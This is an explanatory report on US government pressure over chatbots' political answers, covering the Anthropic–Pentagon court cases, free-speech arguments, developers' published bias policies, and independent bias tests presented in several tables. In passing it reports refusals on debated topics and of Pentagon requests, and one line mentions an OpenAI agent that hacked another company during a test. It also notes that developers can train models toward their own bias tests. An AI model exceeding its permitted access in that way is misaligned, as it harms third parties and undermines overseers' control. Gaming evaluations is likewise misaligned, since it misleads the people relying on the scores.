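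The Pentagon also complained about refusals. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes court records in which Claude declined some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic had developed a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the company later resolved the refusal problems. A government customer therefore got a developer to change what its model would answer, but in a version made for the government and on subjects far from party politics.

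Refusing the last two demands hurt Anthropic's business with the government. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in March the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products in their work for the department. The General Services Administration ended the agreement through which other agencies could buy Claude. ExecutiveGov reports that this happened while GSA was proposing its neutrality terms for AI vendors, so every company reading the draft had a recent example of what could follow a conflict with the government. A surge in public use of Claude, which Harris and Cho mention in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, was some compensation.

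The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with opposite results:

- **California.** On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation and permanently blocked it, along with the wider order to federal agencies. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains the distinction she drew. The Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but it may not punish the company for refusing a deal and criticising the government.
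- **Washington, D.C.** On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority rejected the claim of retaliation because, in its view, the exclusion followed from the refused contract terms and not from the company's public statements.

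The second designation therefore remains in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. The administration opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by then.

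Part of the appeals court's reasoning could matter for political content. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once the department had deployed it. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is true of any developer that makes the next release. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials object more broadly that the ruling lets any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor". Applying the law to a chatbot's views on taxes would still be difficult, because the department would have to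 connect those views to a national security risk.

### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from censoring political speech, and the Supreme Court has held that officials may not get around this by threatening private companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court ruled unanimously for the National Rifle Association, which accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in Platformer that the same rule allows Bailey to enforce Missouri's consumer protection law but not to use the threat of it to change how companies' products rank a president.

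Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, made the same argument against Trump's purchasing order on the day it was signed. In letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, Markey (2025) called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged them to fight it. He argued that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions would have a strong financial incentive to avoid answers that upset the administration, especially under such a vague standard of neutrality. He counted congressional investigations as part of this pressure. His evidence that Republicans applied a double standard is weaker. He quoted a post in which Grok wrote that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, but a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its own training.

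Roose's *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* reports that officials who worked on the order told him pressure through procurement was necessary to stop developers from tilting their models. Their legal argument is that the order sets a neutral standard for contractors and leaves private speech alone. This argument has some merit, since nobody has a right to a federal contract. In a 2013 case about aid organisations, the Supreme Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that control what a recipient says elsewhere. By that test, a requirement for the government's own copy of a chatbot is fairly safe, but one that forced a company to change its public version would be much harder to defend.

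States may investigate deception, as Bailey says in his defence, and a company that advertised a chatbot as politically neutral while secretly training it to favour one party could well be deceiving its customers. But his letter to Microsoft doesn't quote any advertisement or promise the company made. It objects to a ranking, which is an opinion that a reader can reject, and asks for documents to find out whether there was any deception behind the ranking. His choice of targets also makes the consumer protection motive less convincing. Platformer observed that Bailey had sent nothing to xAI, although Grok had just been calling itself "MechaHitler".

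The courts may never settle the matter. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that the formal rule makes little difference if companies find it easier to appease officials than to resist them. Users would have trouble suing in their place, because they would have to show that government pressure caused the chatbot to change. The Supreme Court dismissed *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which Bailey's own state had brought over the Biden administration's pressure on social networks, because the plaintiffs could not show that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had caused the removal of their posts.

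### Why these cases are easier to date

A general rule rarely has a single date. About 15 months passed between the American order and the last of the contract terms, and a company could have adjusted its models at any time during or before that period. Chandrasekhar's complaint has a specific date, a named company and an exact question that anyone could ask again the next morning. A new model or a change of strategy is less likely to confuse a comparison over such a short interval.

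Dates are most useful for ruling out causes, as in Turkey's case. They are less useful for proving that a demand worked, because officials tend to complain about answers that are already causing a scandal, which makes it hard to separate the effect of government pressure from that of bad publicity. The only record of the earlier answer may also be a screenshot of one conversation, and a company can patch one answer without changing the model's overall politics.

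Asking about people on whose behalf no official had complained would separate some of these causes. If Gemini had become more careful about Modi but not about other leaders whom critics call fascist, the minister's complaint would be a likely explanation. If it had become equally careful about all of them, a general policy on elections would explain the change just as well. Missouri's letters offered a better comparison, because Bailey wrote to four of the companies whose chatbots were in the test but not to xAI or DeepSeek. Repeating the question about presidents many times on all six chatbots, before and after 9 July 2025, would have shown whether only the four threatened companies' chatbots changed their answers.

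## What American developers changed and what they said about it

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all published accounts of how they handle politics in their models, and none names a government demand as a reason for a change. That is weak evidence, since a company that altered political answers to please officials would have little reason to say so. The dates are more informative, because some of the work came before President Trump signed the purchasing order on 23 July 2025.

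| Date | Before or after the order | What the company published | Layer | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Before | OpenAI's revised Model Spec | Mainly post-training | Intellectual freedom |
| 5 April 2025 | Before | Meta's bias figures for Llama 4 | Not stated | Removing bias, chiefly a left lean |
| 15 July 2025 | Before | OpenAI's plans for a new bias test | None | Helping users make up their own minds |
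| 9 October 2025 | After | OpenAI's bias scores for GPT-5 | Not stated | Users' trust |
| 27 October 2025 | After | OpenAI's revised Model Spec | Mainly post-training | Public discussion of how models should behave |
| 13 November 2025 | After | Anthropic's even-handedness scores for Claude | System prompt and post-training | Fairness to users of all views |
| 29 October 2026 | After | OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec | Mainly post-training | More capable models |

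"Before" here means only before the purchasing order. Trump had already signed an order on 23 January 2025 calling for AI free of ideological bias, and in March Jim Jordan's House committee asked all three companies for documents.

### OpenAI's rules of February 2025

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. In the version of 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to be objective by default. A model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should describe the laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side. On contested subjects, it should present the strongest arguments for each position, giving each one space in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. OpenAI made exceptions for settled facts and fundamental human rights, so a model should answer plainly that slavery is wrong.

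The document's sample answers are more revealing than its principles. A model may respond to a question about affirmative action by giving both cases or by stating that it has no opinion. If someone asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the model should warmly say yes, and a lecture about marginalised communities counts as a violation. OpenAI also rejects refusals on sensitive subjects, calling them "a form of agenda". Its examples of bad answers about Tiananmen Square include a flat refusal and a tourist-style description of the square that leaves out the massacre.

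One sample question bears directly on the government's influence. It asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and the correct answer is "Yes". Five months later, Trump's order cited a chatbot's opposite answer as an example of what was wrong with AI. Anyone who noticed a later version of ChatGPT answering "yes" might credit the order, but OpenAI had already written the rule. (Both were probably reacting to the same kind of widely shared screenshots.)

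OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it based the revision on outside feedback and its own research. It also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and made some edits in response. The announcement came three weeks after Trump took office, and Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT* raised the possibility that OpenAI wanted to please the new administration, while also pointing to a broader shift in Silicon Valley. The timing fits that suspicion, but OpenAI had already told models to assume an objective point of view in the first Model Spec, from May 2024. Trump's return could explain, at most, the new emphasis on intellectual freedom and on answering controversial questions.

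OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, but The Verge reported that the February announcement did not immediately change how ChatGPT behaved. In OpenAI's early tests, its models followed the rules better than its best system from the previous May, and the company credited most of the gain to better training rather than to the new wording. Those tests covered the whole Model Spec, so they don't show how much political answers improved.

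### Meta and the left lean of Llama

Meta makes the Llama models and publishes their weights. When it released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it included a short passage on political bias in its announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Meta wrote that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the kinds of training text available on the internet. It then compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3 in three ways:

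- The refusal rate on debated topics fell from 7% to below 2%.
- Unequal refusals fell below 1% on a set of debated questions. These are presumably cases in which the model helps one side and turns the other away.
- Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok.

The third comparison is hard to interpret without the rates. If Llama 3.3 leaned strongly in 40 of 100 answers, Llama 4 would still do so in 20, but if Llama 3.3 did so in only 4, Llama 4 would do so in 2. Meta's announcement also doesn't define a strong lean or include the questions.

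404 Media ran the headline *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* and objected that Meta was worried specifically about left-leaning bias, while most research on bias concerns discrimination against minorities. Meta's figures don't establish a shift to the right, because a model can halve its strongly slanted answers by giving more balanced ones, without changing direction on any issue.

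Meta did not say which layer it had altered. It blamed the training text, but it had also rebuilt its post-training for Llama 4, dropping more than half of the examples it judged easy and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and learns from their scores. Meta made those changes to improve reasoning, coding and mathematics, but they might also have lowered the refusal rate. Unlike with Grok 3, outsiders can still compare the old and new models, because anyone with both sets of Llama weights can ask them the same questions.

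Some researchers doubted that fewer refusals were an improvement. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI told Axios, in *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), that refusals help make a model usable for many people, and that he didn't know why Meta would advertise having fewer. His argument is good for dangerous requests but weaker for a question about gun control, where a refusal withholds information that is freely available elsewhere.

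Meta gave no political reason for the change. It had received Jordan's letter 23 days earlier, but the letter was not about slanted answers. Meta described the work as ongoing. Its choice of Grok for comparison is more suggestive of a political motive, since Grok's owner had marketed it as the alternative to "woke" chatbots, but Meta might have chosen it to impress users, officials or both.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

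On 15 July 2025, eight days before the order, OpenAI announced in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that it was developing new tests for political bias. It had spent several months holding feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. It wanted these tests to replace multiple-choice political quizzes, because few people use ChatGPT for that. The order therefore can't have started the project, though OpenAI may have expected such an order.

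OpenAI published the results on 9 October in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 questions, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes. The neutral version on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. Two versions lean mildly to the left or right, and two are angry. One of the angry versions is an attack on "racist border militarization", and the other combines a claim that the country is being invaded with a question about why the military isn't securing the border.

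GPT-5 Thinking then grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five kinds of bias, and an answer to the question about an invasion could fail on any of them:

| Kind of bias | An answer that would count |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Puts "invaded" in scare quotes to belittle the user's view |
| User escalation | Agrees that the country is under attack and adds angrier language |
| Personal political expression | Gives sending troops as the chatbot's own opinion |
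| Asymmetric coverage | Lists only the arguments for sending troops |
| Political refusal | Declines to discuss the border without a valid reason |

This test combines stance, refusals and even-handedness with tone in a single score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 did better than the older models on all five parts of the score, so by its account the better total does not hide a decline in any one of them. None of the five parts measures factual accuracy, so the test corresponds to the order's ideological neutrality principle and hardly at all to truth-seeking.

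The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced scores by about 30%. That would lower o3's score to about 0.097 and GPT-4o's to about 0.075. These are small changes near the bottom of the scale. But even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so no model could realistically reach zero, and GPT-5 achieved more than 30% of the reduction that was possible.

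The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. The models may lean left, or OpenAI's liberal questions may have been more provocative, since it is difficult to match angry questions for strength.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, for example, as many as one political response in 100 could show bias.

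OpenAI did not explain what it changed to get the improvement. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, 15 days after the order, so OpenAI must have done most of the training before Trump signed it. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o and o3 in many ways, and following instructions better in general could have lowered its bias score without any political adjustment.

OpenAI's stated motive is that people will learn from ChatGPT only if they trust it to be objective. Axios, in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), discussed the results alongside the July order and noted that companies did not know how to comply with it. Publishing a test would help with compliance. Two months later the budget office told agencies that they could ask vendors for the results of bias tests, and OpenAI already had some to show. The order may have affected what OpenAI chose to publish, even if it had little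 effect on GPT-5.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic gave the fullest account of its methods. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (13 November 2025) describes two of them, including the system prompt of the Claude app. Anthropic had recently added instructions to this prompt telling Claude to keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, prefer neutral terms and give the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic found that the system prompt can make a substantial difference, though Claude does not always follow it.

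In post-training, Anthropic rewards answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones. Anthropic has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, a year before Trump returned to office. It revises the traits regularly, but the post does not show which ones changed after July 2025.

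The test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair ask for the same kind of work, such as an essay, a story, a joke or an assessment of evidence, but from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported.

Suppose the test had only ten pairs. In one, a user asks for an essay arguing that the Democrats' health policy is better, and another user asks for the same essay about the Republicans' policy. The chatbot writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats and a few bullet points for the Republicans. The grader gives this pair a 20% probability of being even-handed, so it fails if the cut-off is 50%. The other nine pass, so the chatbot scores 90%.

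The score measures how often a chatbot treats the two sides unequally, not which side it favours. It would still be 90% if the Republicans had received the long essay. A chatbot with 81 failures could have treated conservatives worse in all of them, or each side worse in about half.

| Model | Even-handedness | Failed pairs out of 1,350 (approximate) | Tested with its system prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
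| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 41 | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 54 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 68 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 81 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 149 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 459 | Yes |

With 1,350 pairs, chance can move a score of 94% by about 1.3 points in either direction, and probably by more, because the same topics recur. The one-point gap between the two Claude models could therefore be due to chance, and Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. The scores for GPT-5 and Llama 4 are too low for chance to explain, but GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, so its 89% may not apply to ChatGPT.

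In separate measurements, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, while Grok 4 refused almost none. Some of Claude's refusals may follow from its training, since one of the published traits is not to write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", and a request for a persuasive essay is close to a request for such rhetoric.

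Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, an obvious weakness, and checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. These figures are less impressive than they sound because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Sonnet 4.5 was evidently stricter about this. Some of Llama's low score thus depends on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment, which it should under the definition of even-handedness used here.

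Anthropic published no scores for earlier Claude models on this version of the test, so the post does not measure a political shift. Anthropic had reported bias assessments for each new model since February 2025, before the order, but with a smaller manual test. Fortune (2025) connected the November post with the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic itself said that a model that argues better for one side fails to respect users' independence. As with OpenAI, government pressure more plausibly explains the publication of the scores in November than the training, which began early the year before.

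### The limits of a company's own test

GPT-5 was OpenAI's least biased model by OpenAI's own measure but ranked fifth out of six by Anthropic's. The results differed more for Llama 4, with Meta reporting a refusal rate below 2% and Anthropic finding 9%, the highest of the models it tested. Both figures could be correct, because Anthropic requested speeches, jokes and stories as well as answers to questions, and a model may explain the abortion debate but refuse to write a joke about it. A claim that a model is unbiased therefore means little without a list of the tasks used to test it.

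A company can also improve its score by training for its own test. OpenAI wrote that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Anthropic rewards Claude for traits that closely resemble those its graders look for. A company should train for what it values, but its model may then improve more on the company's questions than on other people's. Anthropic reduced this problem for outsiders by publishing its questions and grading instructions, as its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes. OpenAI's post includes sample questions and simplified grading instructions, and Meta's announcement includes neither.

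Companies also choose when to publish, so a company whose new model scored worse than its last could say nothing. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that two competitors scored higher than Claude.

Google's best-known statements about Gemini's politics came before the order and dealt with particular problems, such as the historical pictures and the answer about Modi. They did not include a score for comparing one Gemini release with the next. Gemini's 97% comes from a competitor's test of a single model.

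Scores don't show whether a company acted to satisfy its customers, its critics or the White House. To find out, an outsider would need the dated instructions the company gave its trainers and graders, and companies keep most of those private.

### The Model Spec after the order

The successive versions of the Model Spec are the nearest thing to such a record. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its rules with the views of members of the public, who agreed with its model's rankings of answers about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity, but there were gaps in some areas, including political content. By the 27 October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company had made a few additions to the passage on objectivity and left most of it unchanged.

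In the most relevant addition, OpenAI said that when other people build customised versions of ChatGPT, its consumer product, the models should keep the customisation from introducing biases or omissions that would prevent users from forming informed opinions. This resembles the order's rule against hidden partisan judgments. OpenAI also asked for respectful context on less mainstream traditions, such as the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A third addition lets a model explain that a theory has no evidence behind it but not condemn it wholesale. Comparing the February and October texts can't show whether OpenAI made these edits before or after 23 July.

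OpenAI kept an example in which a business that builds on its models instructs them to oppose affirmative action. OpenAI generally allows this, and the user may never find out. The same hidden instruction would probably breach the order in a product sold to a federal agency, so if OpenAI had revised the document to match the order, it would probably have changed this example first.

In the October 2025 text, OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes to how the models in its consumer products behave, including changes made through system messages or because of local laws. This could help researchers, because OpenAI should then disclose any significant change it makes to ChatGPT because of a censorship law. The promise covers much less of what happens in the United States, where the order is a purchasing condition and Missouri's letters asked for voluntary compliance. A company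 that changed its model early to avoid trouble could also correctly say that no law had required the change.

In March 2026 OpenAI added a pledge, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. The pledge rules out the fastest and cheapest way to slant the chatbot. Only the general rules on objectivity cover post-training, where a slant would be harder to see.

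The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the rules around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's stated reason is that more capable models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* places the update in the context of scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked another company during a test. Partisan politics doesn't seem to have been the motive.

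In the reorganisation, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed advice on style but kept objectivity among its firmer rules, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A model may adopt a political perspective when a user or developer explicitly asks for one, but it should not infer one from the user's apparent views. In a new example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. The good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics, while the bad one complains about the court's conservative majority.

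The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worries that a model might learn the wrong lesson from having to be warned against this. But the warning addresses a real fault, since the Princeton team found a slight lean of this kind in ChatGPT's answers. Thezvi also compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. So across at least three versions in 20 months, OpenAI's written standard for political answers changed much less than Washington's demands did.

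### Government editions

Most of these commitments concern public products, but developers also sell separate editions to governments. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, six months before the order, so that agencies could run its models inside their own cloud systems for security and control over data. Anthropic's Claude Gov also differs from the company's public models in which national security requests it refuses. Neither company presented its edition as having different politics.

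Their rules would allow it, however. OpenAI encourages organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its transparency and customisation principles but doesn't require them to. Customers can also override its default of objectivity with explicit instructions. Anthropic states that customers who use Claude through the API don't have to follow its even-handedness standards and may configure the model to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. An agency could make its copy more neutral than the public one, or less neutral, without either company changing the model's weights.

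That would be very hard to detect from outside. No one seems to have published a comparison of how a government edition and its consumer counterpart answer the same political questions. Agencies could run one, since they have access to both.

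## Independent measurements before and after the American order

Companies choose their own tests and decide when to publish the results, so outsiders' measurements are better evidence of whether chatbots changed after July 2025. Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes and found little change in the first months except in Grok. More detailed tests in 2026 show no general improvement in even-handedness since the order. They also show a political shift in Grok, which stopped agreeing with strongly liberal users about abortion but kept agreeing with conservative ones.

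### Matched topics from the left and the right

The longest series comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit unrelated to the government's CAISI. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) compared 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The researchers drew up 50 pairs of topics, each with one that Americans link with the left and one they link with the right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked every model to explain how good, how bad, how right and how wrong each topic is, wording each question five ways, for 1,000 pairs of requests per model.

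GPT-5.5 then judged the answers and produced two scores:

- **Sentiment Consistency.** The judge reads both answers in a pair together and looks for 38 ways of slanting a text, such as hedging only one side's claims. It decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The score is the average over all pairs, and higher is better.
- **Helpfulness Consistency.** The judge reads each answer separately and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The score is again the average.

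Each score makes up for a weakness in the other. A model that is equally cautious with every request does well on the first and badly on the second, while a model that accepts any premise does the reverse.

One published pair of responses shows how a model loses points. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when the researchers asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements.

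Neither score has a left-right direction, so a developer could replace a left lean with an equally strong right lean without changing the results. GPT-5.5 would have received the same scores if it had listed ten harms of Islam and protected Christianity. The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is also misleading, because the score is an average of helpfulness. A model that fully answered every request about left topics and refused every request about right ones would score 50%, and so would a model that gave partial help on every request. Only the sentiment score could differ between the two models.

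The table shows 19 of the 23 models. The last column is the mean of the two scores.

| Release | Date | Sentiment | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 28.1 | 53.5 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 28.4 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 27.6 | 66.8 | 47.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 34.7 | 87.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 42.6 | 86.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 31.9 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
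| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 35.4 | 50.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 48.6 | 24.4 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 29.8 | 59.0 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.2 | 62.5 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May 2026 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 40.2 | 85.3 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 40.5 | 72.8 | 56.6 |
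| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 30.4 | 78.5 | 54.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 50.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4.2 | By May 2026 | 37.4 | 82.7 | 60.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | By May 2026 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 48.4 |

The four companies' scores have moved in different directions. All four sell or want to sell to the federal government, so if the order had strongly influenced them, their scores should have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's average fell by more than 20 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and then partly recovered. Google's fell, and xAI's rose sharply before dropping below where it had started. Anthropic's has mostly risen, but about half of the rise came before Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released 13 days after the order and must have trained mostly before it.

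Most of OpenAI's fall was in helpfulness, which dropped 36 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, while sentiment dropped 7. GPT-5.2 was apparently much more reluctant to write one-sided texts but only somewhat more slanted, which a federal agency might not object to.

A perfect score would also be undesirable. One pair consists of Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, and Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. Truthful descriptions of the two would differ in tone, and the order gives priority to truth.

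A company that wanted more of this kind of consistency could probably have achieved it with little effort, because the low scores don't reflect a technical barrier. Phan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 prompts and raised its average score from 36.3 to 78.3, above every commercial model they tested. They trained it with the same list of slanting techniques that the test uses, so some of the gain may be specific to this test. But the model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's paired prompts, which it had not trained on.

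The researchers ran the tests through the API, without the instructions that the companies add in their apps. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its app, sentiment rose from 39.3 to 50.8 and helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4. Their average hardly changed (51.8 and 51.6), so someone following only the average would have missed a substantial change that a developer can make in minutes.

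### OpenAI's average with GPT-5 on either side

A simple way to look for an effect of the order is to compare a developer's average score before and after it. For OpenAI, the result depends on which group includes GPT-5. OpenAI released the model after the order but trained it mostly before, so a test of the order's influence should count it with the earlier models.

| Where GPT-5 counts | Average before | Average after | Change |
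|---|---|---|---|
| After the order | 47.4 (four models) | 54.3 (four models) | +6.9 |
| Before the order | 50.8 (five models) | 50.8 (three models) | 0 |

Moving GPT-5 from one side of the order to the other eliminates an apparent gain of seven points. The study also includes an OpenAI model older than GPT-4 (44.4) and one from between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 (40.6). With those two added, the same move turns a gain of about 5 points into a loss of about 1.5.

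The second grouping is better, but it doesn't prove that the order had no effect. It gives GPT-4, from 2023, as much weight as o3, and three or four models are too few for an average to mean much. GPT-5's high score is, however, consistent with OpenAI's own finding that the model was less biased than its predecessors.

Anthropic's paired prompts allow another comparison, because Phan and colleagues ran them on newer models six months after Anthropic published its scores in November 2025. The developers had trained all four older models mostly or entirely before the order.

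| Developer | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |

The two tests used different AI graders, and Anthropic ran Claude and Grok with system prompts, so differences of five or six points mean little. These differences in method probably don't fully explain Grok's 43-point drop. No developer shows a clear improvement.

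### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models political questions that researchers had designed, and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full results:

| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
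|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya, from the right-wing network Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

All of these percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so GPT-5.5's 80% represents 24 answers, and each answer changes a score by more than three points. If the 30 questions were a random sample of political questions, the true figure for GPT-5.5 could be between about 63% and 90%.

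According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

Mediaite ranks Grok with Gemini as "by far the most balanced", but only Gemini usually gave both sides. Gemini did so in 28 of its 30 answers, and Grok in 8. Grok's other answers split almost evenly, with 12 taking the left side and 10 the right.

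Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. DeepSeek, Gab and SpaceX, which now offers Grok, did not respond.

The Post ran its test only once, so the test can't establish The Decoder's conclusion that Trump's campaign against "woke" AI had not changed the chatbots' lean so far. The closest thing to an earlier result is a Stanford study from May 2025, two months before the order, which collected more than 180,000 human judgments of AI answers on 30 topics. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that people saw a left slant in the answers of OpenAI's o3 on 27 of the 30 topics, and that Gemini 2.5 was the least biased model. OpenAI and Google were therefore at opposite ends of the rankings both before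 and after the order. But the Stanford participants rated how slanted an answer seemed, while the Post's reporter recorded whose arguments it contained, so the difference between 27 topics and 24 answers doesn't measure change.

A blogger then repeated the Post's test without some of its conditions and published the results on the forum LessWrong, in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

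| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning one. One fringe question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so a chatbot that says no is not siding with Democrats. About 19 of the 30 questions seem to have remained after the fringe ones were excluded.

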